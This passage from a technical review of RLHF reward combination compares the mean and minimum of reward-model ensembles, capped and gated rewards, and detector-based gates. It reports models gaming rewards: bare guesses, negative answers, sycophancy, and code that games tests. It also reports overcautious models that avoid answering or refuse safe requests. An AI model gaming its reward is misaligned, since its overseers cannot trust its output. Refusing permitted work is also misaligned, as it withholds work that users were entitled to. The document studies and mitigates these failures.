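Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less favorable conclusions about ensembles, especially about taking the minimum. Their reward models learned from human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. The Google team pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave them some five-member ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and others whose members also differed in the pretraining seed. They graded the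 results with a larger reward model of the same family, trained on the same preferences.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen response beat the starting model's, for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. The experimenters chose among 64 responses for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
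| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

In five of the six rows, the order from best to worst is mean, median, minimum, single model. Ordinary random error would produce this order. If five members make independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the combined score has an error variance of 0.20 under the mean, 0.29 under the median and 0.45 under the minimum. The minimum is also too low on average, but that does not affect the ranking of responses. The minimum discards four of the five estimates and does better than the mean only when a few large overestimates matter more than ordinary random error.

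That condition is more likely with weak reward models, noisy labels and strong optimization. The minimum does best in only one row, which has the smallest models. Best-of-64 also optimizes much less than the earlier study's best-of-12,500, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 compared with 8.4.

Using reward models with different pretraining often mattered more than the choice between the mean and the minimum. On summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean had a win rate of 87.3 percent when the models shared a pretrained model and 90.0 percent when they didn't. This difference was larger than the one between the mean and the minimum. In dialogue at the same size, the choice between the mean and the minimum mattered more. The mean of the ensemble with a shared pretrained model, which takes less compute to train, had a win rate of 80.5 percent, higher than the minimum of the ensemble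 with different ones.

Taking a minimum also required a change to the reward models. Preference training fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to every score for that prompt. These constants cancel when responses are compared by their mean score, but they can determine which model's score is the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the scores for each pair toward zero.

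The reinforcement learning results cover the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but not the minimum. At the smallest size and the weakest KL penalty reported, a single dialogue reward model produced a gold score of −0.35. When the ensemble members shared pretraining, the mean reached 0.04 and the mean minus one standard deviation reached 0.24. When their pretraining differed, the mean scored higher, at 1.22 compared with 0.64. The same reversal occurred in summarization. Subtracting the standard deviation seems to have partly made up for a lack of variety among the members, though each figure comes from one setting.

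### Later uses of the minimum

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one network with three linear scoring layers, or heads, instead of three complete reward models, and used the lowest of the three scores. The proxy reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO and three seeds, the gold score rose and then fell when the policy was trained against a single reward model. The three-headed model avoided most of the fall and roughly matched a full ensemble, while using less memory and training time.

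This supports the use of ensembles but provides little evidence about the minimum, because no PPO run used the mean for comparison. The team chose the minimum based on earlier work. They also used only three members because they read that work as showing no gain from more, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from a fourth.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum, in a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Each of several trained policies implies a reward for every response, and the method uses the lowest of these rewards.

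Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are the two ends of one scale. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight toward the lower scores and pays a price β for doing so. The resulting reward is

R = −β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. When β is near zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score. For the response with four scores of 0.2 and one of 3.0, the formula gives 0.70 at β = 10, 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 0.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance-penalized mean with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this is an approximation and can penalize variance too heavily. At β = 1 it gives this response 0.13, which is lower than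 any member's score.

For simplicity, the paper sets the adversary's penalty equal to the KL coefficient used in training. The mean is then close to optimal when the KL penalty is strong, while a weak penalty favors the minimum. This agrees with the earlier finding that the mean worked best with a penalty ten times as large. The paper has no experiments of its own. It attributes the minimum's weak results in the Google study to ensembles that were too small or too correlated, but this explanation fits the data poorly. At the two larger model sizes, the minimum trailed the mean by more in the less correlated ensembles. For 3-billion-parameter models on summaries, it trailed by 1.7 points when the ensemble members were pretrained separately and by 0.5 points when they shared pretraining.

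*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) directly compared the minimum and the mean of five reward models, using each to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab graded each choice by whether the answer was correct, so the measure did not share the reward models' faults. On 120 test problems, the minimum selected a correct answer 10.8 percent of the time and the mean 10.0 percent, a difference of one problem. The best single model, picked on separate data, scored 7.5 percent.

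The study also fitted a weighted sum, estimating how the members' errors vary together and choosing non-negative weights to minimize the variance of the combined error. This sum also selected a correct answer 10.8 percent of the time, and it was the only alternative that did no worse than the plain mean on proxy inflation, the amount by which the combined score overrates the response it selects. The minimum therefore had no advantage over either sum here. The test was small and hard, with one model writing the answers and solving only 3 percent of problems per attempt, and it involved no reinforcement learning. It cannot rule out a modest benefit from the minimum under stronger optimization.

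### Errors that every member shares

No rule can correct an error that all members make. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors by looking at what models did after reinforcement learning:

- In dialogue, about half the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8 percent in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that summaries had in common with the source also doubled.
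- Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter.
- The same training made them less specific, with fewer numbers.

The plotted ensembles used the mean, but the minimum would have the same problem. If every member's score rises by at least 0.5 when an answer becomes a list, the lowest score also rises by at least 0.5. The minimum might have helped somewhat with lists, since only three of the five members raised the share of lists to around half, but every member shifted summary length in the same direction.

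Measured reward hacking after reinforcement learning was higher when the judge was a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than when it was the larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had listed correlation between reward models as a reason their simulation might not apply to real settings.

Afrin and Shihab describe the problem mathematically. Let J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. Then

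variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean, assuming that they share any constant offset for a prompt. With five members and σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors give an error variance of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9 the figures are 0.92 and 0.08. The members agree most when averaging helps least, so a penalty on disagreement does nothing about the most dangerous errors.

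The scores alone cannot reveal a shared error either. If all members overrate lists by one point, their scores are the same as if lists were one point better. Detecting the error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer or a human rating. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging a large ensemble leads to the policy that the gold reward would produce if the members have no systematic bias, and to the policy that the biased reward would produce if they share one.

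Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. The same variance formula gives an effective ensemble size of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This may be too low, because their measure of quality in that test also came from a learned model, and its noise looks like an error shared by all four. Studies of language models as judges report similar reductions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges are equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that judges beyond the fifth add almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors.

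### Several estimates of one goal

All these studies combine several estimates of the same quantity. If every reward model were perfect, their scores would be identical, and the mean and the minimum would be equal. The two differ only because of estimation error, which more preference data or better reward models would reduce.

Unlike the members of an ensemble, rewards for different goals can disagree even when every score is exact. A long correct answer, for example, deserves a high score for correctness and a low one for brevity. Taking the minimum changes what the developer is asking for, because the lowest score alone then determines the reward. Averaging lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another, whereas in an ensemble the high score is evidence that the low one was a mistake. More ensemble members would not have prevented the short wrong answers that Li and colleagues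 observed, because both of their rewards were accurate.

The gold-reward simulations therefore cannot show whether a minimum over helpfulness and safety, or over correctness and brevity, works better than a weighted sum. They also leave out the decision that makes weighted sums hard to tune, which is how much of one goal to give up for another. The reward models in an ensemble are interchangeable at the start, so equal weights are a sensible default.

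## Training on separate helpfulness and safety rewards

Helpfulness and safety can conflict. A response can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for writing malware, or safe but unhelpful, such as a refusal. Most of the experiments below use a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies, judging some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness.

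### The log-sigmoid sum

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced each reward with the logarithm of a probability. (This is not the team behind the 2026 survey of reward hacking.) With h and s as the helpfulness and safety scores of a response, and h₀ and s₀ as the scores of a reference response to the same prompt, the combined reward is

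R = log σ(h − h₀) + log σ(s − s₀)

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models on comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer one response to another as σ of the difference between their scores. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, so the probability that it is good on helpfulness is σ(h − h₀), where h is its helpfulness score and h₀ is the reference score. Subtracting h₀ also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which was a problem when taking the minimum in ensembles.

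The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β weights each response's original probability by exp(R/β). If R is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good and β is 1, training multiplies the response's original probability by that chance. With two goals, the chance of being good on both is the product of the separate chances if the two judgments are independent for a given response. Because the logarithm turns this product into a sum, the rule adds the two rewards but ranks responses by the product of the probabilities, which makes it a soft version of the AND rule.

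An example adapted from the paper shows the difference:

| Response | Chance of being good on helpfulness | Chance of being good on safety | Untransformed sum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The untransformed sum gives both responses the same reward. If the two responses start out equally probable, the log-sigmoid sum with β = 1 makes the balanced one 1.8 times as probable as the lopsided one.

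The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so raising a score adds less reward the higher the score already is. For the lopsided response, raising the safety score adds reward at a rate of 0.55 per point, compared with 0.01 for the helpfulness score. A gain in helpfulness can still make up for a loss in safety, but only up to a limit. If a response has a 0.5 probability of being good on helpfulness, raising that probability to 1 doubles the product. This makes up for a fall in the safety probability from 0.9 to 0.45, but no gain in helpfulness can make up for a larger fall.

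This behavior disappears when both scores are far below their references, because log σ(z) is then almost equal to z. A response 5 points below both references gets a reward of −10.01, and one that is 2 points below on helpfulness and 8 below on safety gets nearly the same, −10.13. The references therefore have to be scores the model can reach. Developers still have to tune a reference for each goal, as they would a weight, because lowering the helpfulness reference makes that reward level off sooner and shifts training toward safety.

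Wang and colleagues tested it on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with two reward models of 220 million parameters. They tuned the baseline by trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the untransformed helpfulness score and reporting the one that did best on their final measure, which was 0.6 under PPO and 0.5 in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. They also varied the KL penalty for both methods, so the two can be compared at equal divergence. They used a larger reward model to judge responses, and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median response on both goals.

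The log-sigmoid sum had a higher win rate than the untransformed sum at every level of divergence from the starting model. At low divergence, where neither method could do much reward hacking, the team attributes the advantage to the AND effect. At higher divergence, the untransformed sum's win rate fell and the gap widened.

This is the best-controlled pre-2025 result in favor of a rule that limits how much a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on the other. However, the joint win rate counts a response as a win only if it wins on both helpfulness and safety, which favors a method designed to satisfy both goals at once. It also doesn't measure how much helpfulness is lost for each gain in safety. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the two reward models, so it may share their errors.

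### Separating the cap from the conjunction

The log-sigmoid transformation limits how much a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. It also caps each reward, so raising an already high score barely increases the reward. The cap helps even with a single reward. Wang and colleagues found that the transformation reduced the model's tendency to turn answers into lists when they trained on helpfulness alone, and reduced stock advice to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer when they trained on harmlessness alone.

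Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied the cap by itself. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on one reward model and compared several ways of reshaping the reward model's score. One, σ(r − r₀), has a floor and a ceiling, while the log-sigmoid has only a ceiling. Another rescales scores linearly by the lowest and highest seen so far. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on a benchmark of general instructions, as judged by the model DeepSeek-V3.

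| Reward | After a full pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Linear rescaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The model trained on the unchanged reward collapsed completely by the end of the pass, while the one trained with the log-sigmoid finished only slightly below its starting point. At their best checkpoints, all the methods did about equally well. A developer who can measure real quality every tenth of a pass, as Fu and colleagues did, can use the unchanged reward and stop early with almost no loss. The reshaped rewards mainly make the choice of stopping point matter less.

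Linear rescaling, which has no curve, did better than the log-sigmoid after one pass, probably because dividing a reward by a large number strengthens the KL penalty relative to it. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved win rates. A curve helped in longer training, when performance declined during a second pass with linear rescaling but not with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which already normalizes rewards, so these results may matter less for systems that use it.

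The study used only one reward, so it cannot test the AND effect, but it suggests that the cap caused much of the wide gap Wang and colleagues found at high divergence. A weighted sum of capped rewards would be a closer comparison for the conjunction than a weighted sum of raw rewards.

### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their rule from economics. The Inada conditions describe a consumer for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. The team applied this idea to the harmlessness score s and left the helpfulness score h alone:

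R = h + T(s)

T(s) = b(s − τ) if s ≤ τ, and T(s) = [(s − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if s > τ

Here τ is the threshold for an acceptable score, b is the slope below it, and γ is the rate at which returns diminish above it. When γ = 1, the function above the threshold becomes log(s − τ + 1). The team tried 24 settings and selected b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0.

Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. Each pair of scores sums to 1. With the transformation, the first totals 3 − 4 = −1 and the second totals 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91. Below the threshold, the rule is still a weighted sum rather than a gate. It gives harmlessness twice the weight, so two extra points of helpfulness offset one point of harm, however harmful the response already is.

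The policy and both reward models had 2 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. The judge rated the new model more harmless than a model trained on the plain equal sum of the two rewards in about 34 percent of cases and less harmless in 11 percent, with ties in the rest. It rated the new model more helpful in 42 percent of cases and less helpful in 39 percent. If these results hold, the new model was safer without being less helpful.

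The model trained on an equal sum of the rewards had clearly learned to exploit them. When asked for hot dog toppings, it suggested none, wished the user a great day with a smiley and added that it was not a doctor. The model trained on transformed rewards suggested onions and garlic powder.

The paper's wider search makes it harder to attribute the numerical gain to the shape of the transformation. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model to the equal-sum baseline, with a tie counted as half a win, so 50 means no difference.

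| Change to the equal sum | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Selected rule: double slope below 0, logarithm above | 61 | 52 |
| Double slope below 0 only | 57 | 59 |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 57 | 27 |
| Constant of 3 added to the helpfulness score | 60 | 52 |
| Constant of 1 added to the harmlessness score | 49 | 63 |

The last two rows come from settings with b = 1 and γ = 0, for which the formula reduces to s − τ on both sides of the threshold (the team ran the same kind of search with the helpfulness score transformed). These settings shift every reward by a constant, which does not change which policy is best. Yet adding 3 to the helpfulness score matched the selected rule to within a point on both measures, and adding 1 to the harmlessness score moved helpfulness by 13 points. The standard errors of about one point account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation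 between training runs. A constant can also disturb early training while the algorithm learns the new average reward, so the effects of these shifts do not reflect random variation alone. Either way, a gain of this size can appear without the Inada shape.

The baseline was also weak because the team never varied its weights. The rule doubles the weight on harmlessness for scores below zero, so the natural comparison would have been a baseline that doubles it for all scores.

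The model in the third row gained 7 points of harmlessness but lost 23 points of helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it had learned to avoid answering. It would have rated well on harmlessness alone, since it won 88 percent of those comparisons, excluding ties.

### A comparison in which the rules barely differed

Both transformations were compared only with a sum. In 2024, Williams compared seven rules, including the weighted sum, the minimum, the soft minimum, the lower quantile and the geometric mean. Each rule combined the scores of the same preference models, one per principle. Every rule produced a model that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to one trained on a single overall preference model. The differences between the rules were too small to distinguish from noise, and the rules predicted human preferences in existing data about equally well.

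One explanation is that there were few pairs of responses on which the rules could differ. If one response beats another on every principle, any rule whose output never falls when a score rises will rank it at least as high. The rules differ only when a response is better on some principles and worse on others, which was probably less common in this study because several of the principles were fairly strongly correlated.

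The test was also not sensitive to the harm that a minimum is meant to prevent. Williams compared the rules on GPT-2-medium, a very small and old model, and asked the judge which response was better overall. A rule that prevented a rare but serious safety failure while slightly lowering everyday quality could have looked no better, or even worse. The human ratings do not show whether this happened, because both human comparisons used models trained with the weighted sum. The study gives good evidence for splitting a preference into separate principles, but its evidence that the combination rule is unimportant applies only to small models and average quality.

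### How well a weighted sum can do

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards are the strongest linear comparator in this group. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added a safety term to the score H of a helpfulness reward model:

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number that a grading model assigns to the response, such as the probability that it contains an apology or judgmental language. To choose the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by written policy. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal comes first, flawed refusals come next and a response with disallowed content comes last. For every pair, the fitting procedure then minimizes

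max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero only when the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 to a disallowed answer and 1 to a refusal. The safety term then has to favor the refusal by at least 3. Because H is part of the fitted total, the weights come out large enough to overcome the helpfulness scores that occur in the fitting data. Within that range, a sum can enforce the same order as a gate. A policy that later finds unsafe answers with much higher helpfulness scores could still break the order.

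The method is also less linear than its formula suggests. Some of the φ values are probabilities that a response belongs to a class such as "ideal", which the team computed by multiplying the probabilities from several separate checks. The team also switched between sets of features depending on whether a request called for a firm refusal, a gentle refusal or an answer, much as the safety tag in *Llama 2* changes which reward counts.

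The table shows the results for the largest models, with researchers judging the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons in the reward model | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Compared with helpfulness training alone, training on human comparisons reduced answered requests by 2.1 points for each point of safety gained, and training with Rule Based Rewards reduced them by 0.3. In an automated evaluation on a larger set of prompts, the reductions were 1.1 and 0.4 points. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the human-data model gained more safety and the last few points may require the largest loss of answered requests. The results show how small this loss can be with a good weighted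 sum, but Mu and colleagues did not test whether a gate would make it smaller.

The team also tried weights set by hand (1 for an ideal response, ⅓ and −⅓ for intermediate classes, and −1 for disallowed content), and then the same weights multiplied by ten. Both sets generally led to more refusals of safe requests than the fitted weights did, though they could also make the model safer. The model trained with the larger weights was about as safe as the one trained on human comparisons and refused far fewer safe requests. The fitted weights were chosen to match a target order before reinforcement learning started, so they were not tuned on its outcome.

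In an early run with human data, the model was perfectly safe but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Too few of the comparisons for safe requests included a refusal as the worse response, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training comparisons.

Two studies from 2023 illustrate why fixed weights are hard to choose in advance. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues subtracted a learned harm score from a helpfulness reward at several fixed weights. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and intermediate weights still did worse than one adjusted during training to keep harm under a limit. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the score beyond which raising a component reward makes responses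 worse depends on how that component correlates with the others. A limit found for one reward alone may therefore be wrong for the combination. Wang and colleagues point out that finding these limits requires measuring true quality.

Weights can be set with less computation by using the ratings themselves. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning they spread evenly over the scale, predict human preferences poorly. They therefore weighted each rule in proportion to exp(−H/2), where H is now the entropy of its ratings. These weights beat equal weights on a benchmark of safety comparisons. The benchmark tests how well a reward model ranks existing responses, and a better ranking does not guarantee a better model after training.

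### A gate controlled by an exploit detector

The second score does not have to stand for a separate goal. It can be an estimate of whether the first score is trustworthy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, multiplied the reward model's score by the output of a detector:

R = P · D^γ

where P is the proxy reward, D the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the response is genuinely good, and γ the severity of the gate. This is a soft gate on the whole reward. It needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

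Two networks train against each other to produce the detector. The hacker learns to write responses that earn a high score from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The detector learns to tell these responses from ones that people preferred, using the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. The detector then stays fixed while the real model trains. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high rewards, the detector's average output was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

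One of the experiments measured sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | – |
| PPO, ungated | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% |
| PPO with a penalty on KL divergence | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% |
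| Mean of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 64.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% |
| Gated by the detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% |

The gate removed nearly all the sycophancy that ungated training had added and lowered helpfulness by 0.6 points. The KL penalty removed less than half of it and lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. On two other models, the gate changed helpfulness by −0.6 and +0.3 points. It also helped in programming, where the share of solutions that gamed the tests fell from 56.9 to 18.4 percent and the share that passed held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. GPT-4o judged the win rates, so the evidence of improvement does not come only from the detector.

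The gate's severity, γ, had to be tuned. Both safety and usefulness improved as γ rose from 0 to 2 for sycophancy, or to 3 for programming. Above those values, exploitation kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress good responses. Protection was strongest against exploits similar to those the detector was trained on. A detector trained only on sycophancy reduced gaming in programming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on programming reduced it to 19.6 percent.

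Beigi and colleagues did not train a model with the same detector as an additive penalty, so the experiment does not show that multiplication caused the gain. Arithmetic suggests that a penalty might have done nearly as well. For a genuine response with a proxy reward of 0.91 and an exploitative one with 0.89, each with its group's average detector output D, the product at γ = 2 gives 0.72 and 0.04, a gap of 0.68. Subtracting 1 − D from the reward gives 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. The two rules differ much only when the proxy reward can grow. If the exploitative response scored 5, subtraction would give it 4.21 and the product 0.22. For a reward that stays between 0 and 1, most of the benefit would come from a good detector, whichever way its output enters the reward.

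## Experiments that pair correctness with an easier reward

A detector can only estimate whether a response exploits the reward. In mathematics and programming, researchers can instead choose an auxiliary reward with an exploit they already know, and count how often the model uses it. Li and colleagues tested the predictions of their two-reward model in this way. They paired correctness with one of four easier rewards:

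- a mathematics response shorter than 200 tokens
- a negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative solution
- a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds
- a program that exits in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed

For mathematics, they trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard problems from the Big-Math collection. Each run lasted 500 steps of GRPO, with eight responses per problem, no KL penalty and a limit of 512 tokens per response. The table gives pass@4 on 1,498 held-out problems. The gate is the anchored one from the earlier sections, with λ = 1.

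| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| AND rule | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Anchored gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

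With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to give only an answer, averaging nine tokens per reply, under both sums and the AND rule. Under the equal sum, it solved 20.7 percent of problems with one attempt and 22.0 percent with four, so it was mostly repeating one guess. All three rules still beat the starting model, but the starting model's responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many of them probably ended before reaching an answer.

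Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate lowered the larger model's pass@4 by 5.3 points and cut its average response from 310 tokens to 175. It lowered the smaller model's pass@4 by 2.8 points and cut its average response from 328 tokens to 220. The size of the bonus needed little tuning. As λ ranged from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for training on correctness alone.

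Short wrong responses made up 8 percent of the larger model's output after correctness-only training and 37 percent after training with the gate, even though the gate never rewards them. The model seems to have learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems it could not. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### When the 0.9/0.1 sum held

The 0.9/0.1 sum did well in one of its four tests. With the negative-answer reward, the larger model scored 0.616, which differs from its score under correctness-only training by no more than the 0.02 that Li and colleagues give as the noise in their held-out results. With the same weights and reward, the smaller model scored 0.040, and 99.9 percent of its answers were negative.

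The smaller model was correct slightly more often before training (6.8 percent of attempts compared with 4.9 percent), so starting accuracy does not explain the difference. A possible explanation, which no run tests, is that the larger model learned more quickly to solve problems. That would leave fewer groups with no correct answer, and it is in those groups that normalization cancels the small weight.

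On the smaller model, the team also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 with the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but at every weight the model ended up giving nearly all negative answers, and only 2 to 3 percent of its answers were correct. With the gate or with correctness alone, 31 percent were correct.

This is the study's only search over weights, and it covers one model and the less realistic of the two mathematics rewards. For brevity, which a developer might want, the study tried only one unequal weighting, 0.9/0.1, so the gate's large lead there is not over a tuned baseline. The team also ran the version of GRPO that skips division by the standard deviation, but only with equal weights, and it collapsed as their theory predicts. Combining it with 0.9/0.1 weights would have been a stronger test, since under the two-reward model this pairing should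 fail only on very hard problems. A KL penalty of 0.01 did not keep the equal sum from failing, a penalty of 1 stopped the model from learning, and the team tried no values in between.

A summed reward that works for 500 steps might still fail later. When a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on an equally weighted sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 percent.

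### Why the AND rule fails where the gate works

The AND rule gives nothing for a short wrong answer, just like the gate, yet it produced the same bare guesses as the equal sum. Li and colleagues say the smaller model stalled at 0.387 under this rule with the negative-answer reward because only the 5 percent of problems with negative solutions can earn anything. That explains slow learning, but not the larger model's collapse to 76 percent negative answers or the bare guesses with the brevity reward.

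The model may resort to guesses because the AND rule rewards so few responses early in training. At the start of the study, the larger model wrote a correct answer 4.9 percent of the time and a short correct answer 0.3 percent of the time. If all problems were equally hard, about 33 percent of eight-response groups would contain a response that the gate rewards, but only about 2 percent would contain one that the AND rule rewards. In those few groups, the AND rule also trains the model away from long correct answers. The model may therefore learn to be brief before it learns much mathematics, and once its replies are nine tokens long, it no longer writes the reasoning it would need to improve. The gate rewards long correct answers from the start, so the model can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later.

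Scoring the finished models under each rule supports this account. These figures come from the larger model's rates of correct, short, and both correct and short responses with the brevity reward:

| Scoring rule | Average score of the model trained on that rule | Average score of the gate-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.604 | 0.572 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| AND rule | 0.205 | 0.332 |

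Under the equal sum, guessing earns more reward, so the problem is the reward rule itself. Under each of the other two rules, the gate-trained model earns much more reward than the model trained on that rule, so those runs failed because training got stuck in a poor solution.

A constrained method in the same study shows how hard it is for a model to stop giving very short replies once it has learned to. The method adds a brevity bonus until half the responses are short, then reduces the bonus to zero within about 20 steps and trains on correctness alone for the rest of the run. The larger model still finished with nine-token replies and a pass@4 of 0.222.

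The AND rule has a further weakness when the easier reward is for negative answers. On problems with positive solutions, the model loses no reward under this rule by giving a negative answer. The gate rewards the correct positive answer, so a negative answer earns less.

### Other models and programming

The explanation above implies that the AND rule should do better when the model already solves many problems, and the Llama results fit this. Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on easier problems, with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. The models initially solved 50 and 55 percent of these problems in a single attempt. The AND rule did not collapse on either model and reached 55 to 62 percent by reasoning within the limit. The equal sum did the same on the larger model but fell to bare guesses on the smaller one. The gate reached 65.7 and 62.7 percent, a modest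 lead over the AND rule. Correctness-only training reached 76.6 percent on both models, so accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower when the gate also rewarded brevity.

The Llama results do not include a 0.9/0.1 sum, although the two-reward model predicts that it would work at these higher success rates. With the negative-answer reward, the contrast was as sharp as before. The equal sum ended at a pass@4 of about 0.08 on both models, and the AND rule ended at 0.083 and 0.235. The gate reached 0.94, within a point of correctness alone.

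In programming, the team used 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out ones. They compared the gate only with equal-weight methods:

| Training reward, 4B model | Fast code, pass@4 | Instant exit, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Anchored gate | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The gate kept the accuracy of correctness-only training and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. It also raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution from 16.4 to 21.5 percent, but it did not improve that share on the smaller model.

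The study also includes the log-sigmoid sum from the previous section, which collapsed like the equal sum. With yes-or-no rewards, each log-sigmoid term takes only two values, so after group normalization the result is identical to an equal sum. The method's soft AND effect requires graded scores, so this collapse is not evidence against the method as its inventors used it.

### Gating a score for reasoning

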